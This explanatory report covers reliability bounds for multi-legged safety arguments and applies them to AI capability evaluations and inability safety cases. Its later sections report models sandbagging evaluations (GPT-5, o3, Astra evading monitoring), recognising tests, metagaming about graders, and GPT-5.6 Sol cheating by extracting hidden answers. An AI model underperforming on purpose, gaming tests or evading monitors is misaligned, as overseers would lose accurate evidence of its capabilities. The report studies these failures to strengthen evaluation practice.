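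Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never has a dangerous failure caused by a design fault, however long it is in use. It may still depart from its specification in details that don't affect safety. The analysis leaves out broken components, which engineers understand better than design faults.

Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The analysis uses two probabilities:

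- p_A is the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- p_B is the chance that B is imperfect. We can think of it as the proportion of imperfect channels among all those that people might build for the same task by the same methods.

Protection fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can't fail unless it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

chance that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B.

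For example, if p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, both channels fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

B is perfect if its design contains no fault, and that doesn't change from one demand to the next. The usual objection to multiplying, that some demands are hard for both channels, therefore doesn't apply here. Once we know both probabilities, learning that A failed on a particular demand gives us no further evidence about whether B is perfect.

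We would still need to know how often an imperfect B fails when A does. Littlewood and Rushby avoid having to estimate this by assuming that an imperfect B always fails when A does, which makes the bound cautious.

#### Uncertainty about the two numbers

In practice, an assessor doesn't know p_A or p_B exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the assessor is 90% sure the engineers understood the reactor. If they did, p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01. If they didn't, both are ten times as high.

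The average value of p_A is then 0.0019, and the average value of p_B is 0.019. Multiplying these averages gives 0.000036. The correct calculation multiplies first and averages afterwards:

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109.

This is three times as large because the two probabilities are high in the same cases. There is dependence again, this time in the assessor's beliefs about the channels.

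If all of this dependence comes from a common cause, the assessor needs only one extra number to account for it. Let C be the assessor's probability that something, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements, makes both channels fail. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values when there is no common cause. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through an example with C at 1 in 100,000 and P_A and P_B each at 1 in 1,000. The bound is then about 1.1 in 100,000, and C accounts for roughly nine-tenths of it.

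#### Why this does not extend to legs

The result for channels does not justify multiplying the doubts about a proof and a test record, even if the proof is treated as the simple channel and testing as the complex one. The multiplication works for channels because p_A describes what happens on a random demand, while p_B describes a fixed fact about a design. The doubts about the two legs both concern fixed facts, namely whether the specification is right and whether the oracle is right, and one misunderstanding can make both wrong.

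### From confidence to a failure probability

So far the result for two legs has been a level of confidence, such as 95%. For their own calculations, the engineers who assess the whole plant need a probability that the protection system will fail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a worst-case rule for converting such a confidence level into a probability of failure.

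Suppose that an assessor has doubt x about the claim that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below y, and will say nothing more. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and in the worst case the pfd is only just below y. With probability x the claim is false, and in the worst case the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

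An assessor who is 99% confident in a pfd below 0.0005 can guarantee only 0.010495, about 21 times as high. Nearly all of that figure comes from the 1% doubt. Doubts are usually much larger than the failure probabilities in the claims, so the rule usually gives a figure close to the doubt.

By this rule, the regulators at Sizewell B would have needed 99.91% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 before treating a pfd of 1 in 1,000 as true.

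Suppose two legs give 95% and 90% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000. If the legs are independent, the combined doubt is 0.005, and the plant's engineers can use a failure probability of about 1 in 167. If nobody knows how dependent the legs are, the combined doubt may be as high as 0.05, and the failure probability they can use rises to about 1 in 20.

#### What a few demands can do

Bishop and colleagues accept that the rule is too cautious to be useful by itself. A short run of successful demands lowers its bound greatly, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. In the example with 99% confidence, 50 demands without a failure reduce the bound from 0.010495 to 0.000573. The worst remaining possibility is then a pfd of about 1 in 50, which is low enough for the system to have had a fair chance of passing all 50 demands.

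The improvement depends on the usual assumptions of a testing leg. Bishop and colleagues report that extensive statistical testing of Sizewell B's software, done after the plant was licensed, supported a pfd of 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

However many demands succeed, the bound never falls below the original y, because the assessor has not said how far below y the pfd might be. The bound can fall below y if the assessor also gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find this probability easier to judge than a tiny failure rate, at least for a simple system.

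#### Two channels in the worst case

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, apply similar reasoning to the pair with one possibly perfect channel. Their assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits would give 1 in 10 million. If the assessor can't say how the two beliefs are linked, the guaranteed figure is about 1 in 20.

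In the worst case, both claims are false together, and when they are, A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. The single-channel rule also gives about 1 in 20 for A alone, so the simple channel adds almost nothing to what the assessor can guarantee.

An assessor who can also state the average and the standard deviation of each belief does much better. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that it is safe to add one standard deviation to each average and then multiply the results, however the beliefs are linked. In the made-up example where p_A and p_B were high together, this gives 0.00021, about twice the correct 0.000109. Some assessors already multiply deliberately pessimistic figures to make up for a lack of independence, and this result shows that adding one standard deviation to each average is enough.

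### Adding evidence or averaging it

Herd and colleagues proposed in 2026 that an assessor add up two bodies of evidence for a claim if they are independent and average them if they are dependent.

Their method can turn counts of evidence into probabilities. With its usual settings, r favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a probability of (r + 1)/(r + 2) that the claim is true, so eight favourable results give 90%. If two legs have eight favourable results each, they count as sixteen when the legs are independent, which gives 94.4%, but as eight when the legs are dependent, which still gives 90%.

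Multiplying the doubts for the same two legs would give 99% confidence. Adding the evidence is more cautious because it treats the second leg as more evidence of the same sort, like a longer test run, whereas multiplying doubts assumes that the second leg removes most of the doubt the first one left.

Averaging can even give less confidence than the stronger leg alone. For example, averaging a leg that has eight favourable results with a dependent leg that has two gives 85.7%, compared with 90% for the stronger leg. That may be reasonable when two teams disagree about the same evidence and neither has a better record. It makes less sense when the weaker leg only repeats part of the stronger one.

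The definition of independence is a greater problem. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if the evidence for them doesn't overlap. Separate test records could meet this condition even if the testers took every expected answer from the same mistaken specification. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that independence often fails in practice, for instance when several measurements use one dataset or one AI model. They leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work.

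### Should anyone use these numbers?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence and found little evidence that any gives trustworthy results. A method's inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed such examples slightly and often got implausible answers. In one case, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such methods to approve a critical system.

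Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged an argument logically sound, so an argument with such a doubtful list of hazards would never reach that stage. If someone did the calculation anyway, their method would give 0.009%, which is suitably low. This reply answers the counterexamples but doesn't provide the experiments or historical studies. The 89.5% for two favourable legs shows that a sound argument can produce a misleading number if nobody states exactly what the sideclaim covers.

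Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. An assessor can use the bounds this way without trusting any single figure. The dependence between the legs hardly matters if 95% confidence is enough for the decision, but if the decision needs 99%, the assessor has to find out whether static analysis would catch what testing missed.

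## What evidence supports a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

Developers usually support such a claim by giving the model tasks that resemble parts of the harmful activity and reporting that it failed them. They may add exercises with experts, trials with volunteers, tests by outsiders and comparisons with earlier models. Some of this evidence could form separate legs, but much of it supports subclaims that a single argument needs.

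*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) observes that the safety frameworks AI companies use to manage severe risks already imply an inability argument. A framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the company tests whether each model has crossed them. To turn this into a safety case, the company must also explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

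### The standard argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument in six steps. The argument has to hold even if the developer removed every restriction on the model, so it can't rely on safeguards.

1. A red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, identifies strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
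3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has trained it to do them.
4. This training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is nearly as good as real attackers, and the AI itself, at finding harmful strategies.

For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the proxy task might be a set of questions about weapon development, which the model passes if it answers more than half correctly.

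Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one, because a single success proves the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers used the model badly. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of people doing the task. They consider failure after such training to be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, but they list several ways it could mislead. The examples may be too few or too similar, or the training may go wrong technically. The model may be able to do the task by a method the examples don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training to hide its ability.

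The last two steps are partly predictions. After release, users may find better ways to prompt the model or write software that makes it more capable. A developer can allow for this with a margin of safety, by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose margin covers a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. Once these improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

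### A version for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the argument to cyberattacks. They start from risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person without technical skills uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers that run critical national infrastructure. Developers should test at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

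The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find text hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another whether it can exploit them. The threshold is the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker above an unskilled person. If the unskilled person and the model together score below it, the model has not raised that person to the apprentice's level.

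Developers need to know how well real apprentices would score. Goemans and colleagues suggest measuring this with volunteers, but volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers and face different practical constraints. They write that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data on how people perform.

The template also requires evidence that the testers elicited the model's full ability. They should keep improving the model's prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. They must also rule out that the model is deliberately underperforming, which Goemans and colleagues considered very unlikely for the models of 2024.

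None of this works for entirely new kinds of attack, because nobody knows what to test. For those, the template relies on the developer noticing an attack after release and taking the model offline, so this part of the argument depends on the developer's response rather than on the model's inability. It is especially weak for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

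### Why the steps form one leg

The standard argument needs every step to support the claim. Without good proxy tasks, the model's failures are no evidence about real attacks. Even with good tasks, failures are only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability if elicitation was poor.

Using several test setups doesn't necessarily create several legs either. In the cyber template, trials with people cover an attacker who chats with the model, and automated tests cover an attacker who builds a program that lets the model act by itself. A good result in the trials can't make up for a bad one in the automated tests, because the attacker would choose to build the program.

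For illustration, suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six steps and treats them as independent. The assessor's confidence that all six hold is then 0.95^6, or about 74%. If a step fails, the model may still lack the capability, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so.

Dependence between the six steps raises confidence, whereas dependence between legs lowers it. If the steps always held or failed together, confidence would be 95% instead of 74%. Two legs that always failed together would give no more confidence than one. An assessor who mistakes subclaims for legs will therefore also misjudge whether dependence between them raises or lowers confidence.

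#### How much confidence could the template give?

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried to calculate confidence in the part of the cyber template that covers the response to new kinds of attack, not the part that covers capability tests. The claim was that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. This required three subclaims: monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day, the developer would revise its safety case within five days, and it would then take the model offline within another day.

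The argument had seven components, including four premises that link the evidence to the claim. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. According to the study, this would probably be extremely difficult, because some of the components are predictions about people, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable product. With the same confidence in each component, an argument with 20 components would give only about 86% confidence in its claim.

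The study combined the confidence in each component in two ways. The first method multiplies the confidence values, which assumes the components are independent. The study questions this assumption because the same budget and staff may affect both detection and shutdown. The second method adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from one. The study says this method also assumes independence, but the result is a valid lower bound even without that assumption, because the chance that at least one component is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

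The study also used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to simulate a panel of 50 experts, each estimating how likely eight objections to the template were to hold. The average estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight, including the objection that commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. Repeating the exercise changed the estimates little, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

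The study suggests that confidence might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim, which would make the safety case multi-legged. Goemans and colleagues likewise ask whether developers could combine individually inadequate sources of evidence into something adequate.

### Which kinds of evidence could be separate legs?

Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, lists a wide range of tests for biological risk. These included knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, expert red teaming and trials of whether people planned better with the model's help. Anthropic still could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

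Automated tests can form a leg if they come with the rest of the standard argument. They are easy to repeat and give every model the same tasks. However, a second set of questions usually strengthens that leg rather than adding a new one, because both sets depend on the same elicitation and on similar reasoning from test scores to real harm.

In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and they or other experts judge its answers. This could be a separate leg of the argument, since specialists can notice poor judgement or impractical advice that a multiple-choice test would miss. However, red teaming shows only what these specialists could obtain in the time they had. If the same people also chose the automated tasks, they may have overlooked the same route to harm in both.

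An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. It could be a leg that requires fewer inferences than the others, because it measures what people achieve instead of estimating it from the model's score. It still needs participants who resemble the attackers, and enough of them to detect a difference that matters.

Outside evaluators provide a separate leg only if their work differs from the developer's. Rerunning the developer's tests or reviewing its results protects against mistakes in running or interpreting the tests, but not against badly chosen tests. Evaluators would add more by choosing their own tasks and their own methods of eliciting the model's abilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested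 Anthropic's newest model before its release in November 2026. Their results could support a leg only for the risks they examined.

Comparison with an earlier model is usually not a separate leg, because it depends on the earlier model's safety argument. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Such comparisons are reasonable evidence, but if the tests missed an ability in the earlier model, the comparison carries the mistake over to the new one. A developer also cannot use this reasoning for its most capable model, for which the question is most urgent.

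### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues reported it in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic material.

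In the group with AI models, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the group without them. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with the models raising the completion rate by about six percentage points, which would nearly double it. The group with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

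Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't show that the models gave no help.

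The trial also provides no direct evidence about later models. It didn't include Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos 5 or its successors, Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer who cites it for one of these models has to assume that the newer model helps novices no more than the old ones did. The developer's other tests would have to support that assumption, so the trial would no longer be an independent leg.

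Repeating the trial with a current model would provide useful evidence for claims about novices, but little for a claim about expert teams that want to design a new weapon, because such teams can already do the work that most of the volunteers failed to do.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In November 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that they had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, so a finding about the model's ability applies to both.

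The blogger thezvi quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then scored the teams' reports.

| Result | What it suggests about the claim of inability |
|---|---|
| No report, with this or any earlier model, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Supports it |
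| The model cited research of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were | Supports it |
| Graders thought that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Counts against it |
| 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model | Counts against it |
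| Teams had trouble with the product and its tools, not necessarily because of the model | Weakens the results that support it |

The model clearly saved experts time, so the claim that it lacks the dangerous capability depends mainly on its poor judgement and the low feasibility scores. The last row matters because, if faulty tools held the teams back, a determined group with better software might produce a more feasible plan. Poor elicitation weakens an automated test in the same way.

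#### How Anthropic combined the evidence

Anthropic reached its conclusion by overall judgement. According to thezvi, the company collects a lot of data and then decides whether the modest rise in ability is enough to cross the threshold. He agrees with the decision about CB-2 but wants Anthropic to state what result would have changed it. He also doubts the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

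In an outside review of the previous model, Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR concluded that Anthropic's finding depended mostly on the model's failures in red teaming by experts and non-experts. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026. If reviewers rejected the red-teaming evidence, the automated tests would have to support the claim alone, which they probably could not do.

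The results thezvi quotes don't include an estimate of how likely different parts of the evidence were to mislead together. The scores, time estimates and comments on judgement all come from the same kind of exercise with the same tools. They are several measurements within one leg of the argument, so an assessor should not multiply the doubts about them as if they were independent.

The decision is also binary, so it doesn't show changes in confidence. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it again found that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

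#### A change in the claim

Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version covered models that could help moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. Under the new version, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, not a substantive change.

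The new wording appears to describe a higher level of ability. If so, the same test results give more confidence that a model is below the threshold, even though the model is no safer. The weaker claim at Sizewell B had a similar effect. When comparing Anthropic's findings before and after the change, this extra confidence would not be a sign of better evidence.

### Where developers can no longer use the argument

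Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to work only for relatively weak AI systems. They reasoned that a system that could do half of all paid mental work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. By the end of 2026, developers had stopped using inability arguments for some risks but still used them for others.

Anthropic no longer relies on a claim that its leading models lack dangerous capabilities related to known chemical and biological weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026, and later did the same with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. This means the company applies safeguards as if these models could help someone make a weapon, without requiring proof that they can.

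OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber capabilities in September 2026. Its 1 September post, listed by ConductAtlas (2026) as *Path to Astra: critical capabilities and frontier safeguards*, presents the capabilities and safeguards together. In November, BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* linked to news of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, that can find and exploit security flaws.

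Anthropic could hardly use the 2024 cyber template for its newest model either. One of the template's two proxy tasks is finding vulnerabilities, and Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5.2, the public version, has classifiers that block high-risk requests such as writing code to exploit a vulnerability.

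Once a model has a dangerous capability, the claim that it lacks that capability is false, and adding more legs to the argument can't help. The developer needs a different claim, usually that safeguards will stop people from using the capability to cause harm, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. This argument still includes a claim of inability, that neither the users nor the model can get around the safeguards, and testers have to support that claim with red teams and elicitation too.

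## Which assumptions do the AI legs share?

Automated tests, expert red teaming, uplift trials and comparisons with earlier models depend on much the same five assumptions: that the testers elicited the model's full ability, that the model did not deliberately underperform, that the scoring and test items are sound, that the harm scenarios are the right ones, and that the model tested is the one people will use. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt each assumption.

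Goemans and colleagues record such assumptions as side-claims, much as Bloomfield and Rushby do. For example, one step of their cyber template goes from "the model fails these tasks" to "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities", with the side-claim that the tasks and test conditions resemble the real world. A developer who wrote out every leg this way could look for side-claims that recur. The table does this for the usual kinds of evidence.

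| Assumption | Automated tests | Expert red teaming | Uplift trial | Comparison with an earlier model | Direction of error if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers elicited the full ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Towards "unable" |
| The model tried | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Towards "unable" |
| The scoring and test items are sound | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Either way |
| The harm scenarios are the right ones | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Towards "unable" if a scenario is missing |
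| People will use the model that the testers examined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually towards "unable" |

*Whether each kind of evidence needs each assumption.*

Experts can recognise a badly written question, and an uplift trial measures what people achieve, so both depend less on an answer key than automated tests do. Red teamers can also explore harms that nobody listed. A comparison may still rank two models correctly if the testers failed to bring out the full ability of either, but not if the newer model needs different software to do its best. Outside evaluators who collect the same kind of evidence as the developer need the same assumptions. The legs also share staff and deadlines, so a rushed team may work less carefully on all of them.

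The direction of an error affects whether anyone will notice it. Suppose one fault affects three legs. If it pushed each leg towards "able" or "unable" at random, all three would give "unable" only one time in eight. The other seven times, at least one leg would give "able", and somebody would probably investigate. If the fault always pushes towards "unable", all three give "unable" every time, and an assessor may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

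### Did the testers elicit the model's full ability?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The main difference was the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap.

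Goemans and colleagues advise improving the set-up until further work brings little gain, but that might not have closed this gap. In the Standard harness, raising the effort from high to extra high added 4.5 percentage points, and raising it to maximum added another 3.4. A tester could have concluded that the model was near its limit, even though changing the harness would have added 36 points. At maximum effort, the run with the better harness also cost less, about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness.

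These scores come from harmless puzzle games, so we can't use them to estimate how much a better harness would add on a test about weapons. Dangerous-capability tests also have their own elicitation problem, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses a question it could have answered, its score understates its ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes. OpenAI compares the scores with thresholds based on how well human experts did.

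| Test | Score if refusals count as failures | Score if refusals count as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the tacit knowledge test, the same answers can put the model well below the threshold or above it, depending on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, and the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, and that method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

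OpenAI's choice to count refusals as successes is cautious, since it can only make the model look more capable. For its higher threshold, which concerns help for experts creating new threats, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra to avoid refusals. This version did slightly better than the ordinary one on two of three new tests of biological prediction and slightly worse on the third, and it did not reach any of the thresholds. Refusals therefore don't seem to explain the low scores, although better software or further training might still raise the scores. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" on what the model could do.

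Red teaming and uplift trials also need good elicitation, and the expert teams who worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 had trouble with its tools. Poor elicitation can hide an ability but can't create one, so it biases every leg towards the conclusion that the model lacks the ability.

### Did the model try?

A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform only when the result matters, though evaluation awareness doesn't lower a score by itself.

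In March 2026, OpenAI described how this awareness grew during the training of its earlier model o3. At several points in a stage of training meant to improve o3's abilities, researchers gave it alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and examined the reasoning it wrote out before answering. The rate at which o3 recognised these evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training did not include them.

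The rate stayed at zero on capability evaluations, the kind that an inability argument uses. This is somewhat reassuring, but a broader behavior that OpenAI calls "metagaming" became more common in both kinds of evaluation. In metagaming, the model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor its work.

Newer models recognise alignment evaluations more often than older ones. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and its short testing time, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 also expressed awareness significantly more often than earlier Claude models.

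Researchers who rely on a model's written reasoning can miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic describes rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". In one of OpenAI's tests of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%, between the end of ability training and release. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down.

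Researchers have also observed deliberate underperformance. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, from Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in evaluations to avoid losing capabilities. In another test, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, although its instructions gave it no goal that a low score would serve.

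OpenAI compared this test with a variant in which a low score would block deployment. During training, o3's reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the original version, where it had a reason to score badly. A real inability argument may create a similar incentive, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability may restrict the model or delay its release.

None of these results shows that a model has hidden a dangerous capability in a real safety assessment. The scenarios were artificial, and in some tests the researchers told the model to underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI writes in the system card that if the model tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

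A model that deliberately underperformed could make every leg wrongly suggest that it is "unable". It could fail the automated tests, give poor advice to red teamers and volunteers, and appear no more capable than its predecessor. Uplift trials might be less vulnerable if volunteers' conversations look like ordinary use. When OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, far below the rates in Apollo's tests. But the rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was only 0.76%.

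### Are the scoring and test items sound?

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

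| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success overstates that ability if it couldn't. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust.

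METR still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An assessor who treated this conclusion as a leg fully independent of OpenAI's own tests would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

#### Faulty items and graders

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because some of the flaws were probably in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another published flaw from memory instead. When OpenAI repeated the test with flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory does not fully explain its improvement.

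Another cybersecurity test, SEC-bench Pro, had a fault with the opposite effect. Its public grader could not accurately trace the cause of each crash, which capped scores. OpenAI improved the grading by adding a second AI agent to check the work. AI graders could introduce a new shared assumption if developers use them in several legs, because language models tend to make some of the same errors.

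Each question in a protein test offered five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software, which could have raised their scores. The finished Astra and a helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Choosing one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, so a score of zero probably reflects more than a lack of knowledge about proteins. The models may, for instance, have named several candidates or none.

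OpenAI is retiring that test, along with one in which models designed DNA sequences. In the DNA test, another computer program scored each sequence by predicting how well it would work. A model could get a better score by copying the program's mistakes, and a design that worked in a laboratory could lose points if the program misjudged it.

Developers can also run a sound test incorrectly. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on its health benchmarks 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluations.

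These faults bias results in different directions and mostly affect one test at a time, so a second test with different items and a different grader may expose them. Thresholds are more likely to cause shared errors. OpenAI writes that it had difficulty choosing thresholds for its three new biological tests, and it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts for all three. If the experts' answers led OpenAI to set the thresholds too high, all three tests could wrongly support "unable".

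#### When cheating and underperformance are connected

A model that reasons about its grader may cheat on a test if it expects a high score to benefit it, and underperform if it expects a high score to be penalized. During o3's training, OpenAI saw the model reason more about what an environment rewards and search for a grader that it assumed was there. This one tendency can therefore make two of the assumptions false, even though cheating raises a score and underperformance lowers it.

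METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned that they had learned to avoid detection. Similarly, in Littlewood and Wright's model, an assessor who saw too many clean tests began to doubt the oracle, which decides whether each test passed.

### Are the harm scenarios the right ones?

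Developers choose tests according to where they think an attacker would get stuck. OpenAI hypothesises that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so its four tests for that group all concern laboratory knowledge. Its current tests for experts who want to create new threats all concern biological design. If OpenAI is wrong about an obstacle, or attackers have another way round it, a model's poor results on all the related tests would give little reassurance.

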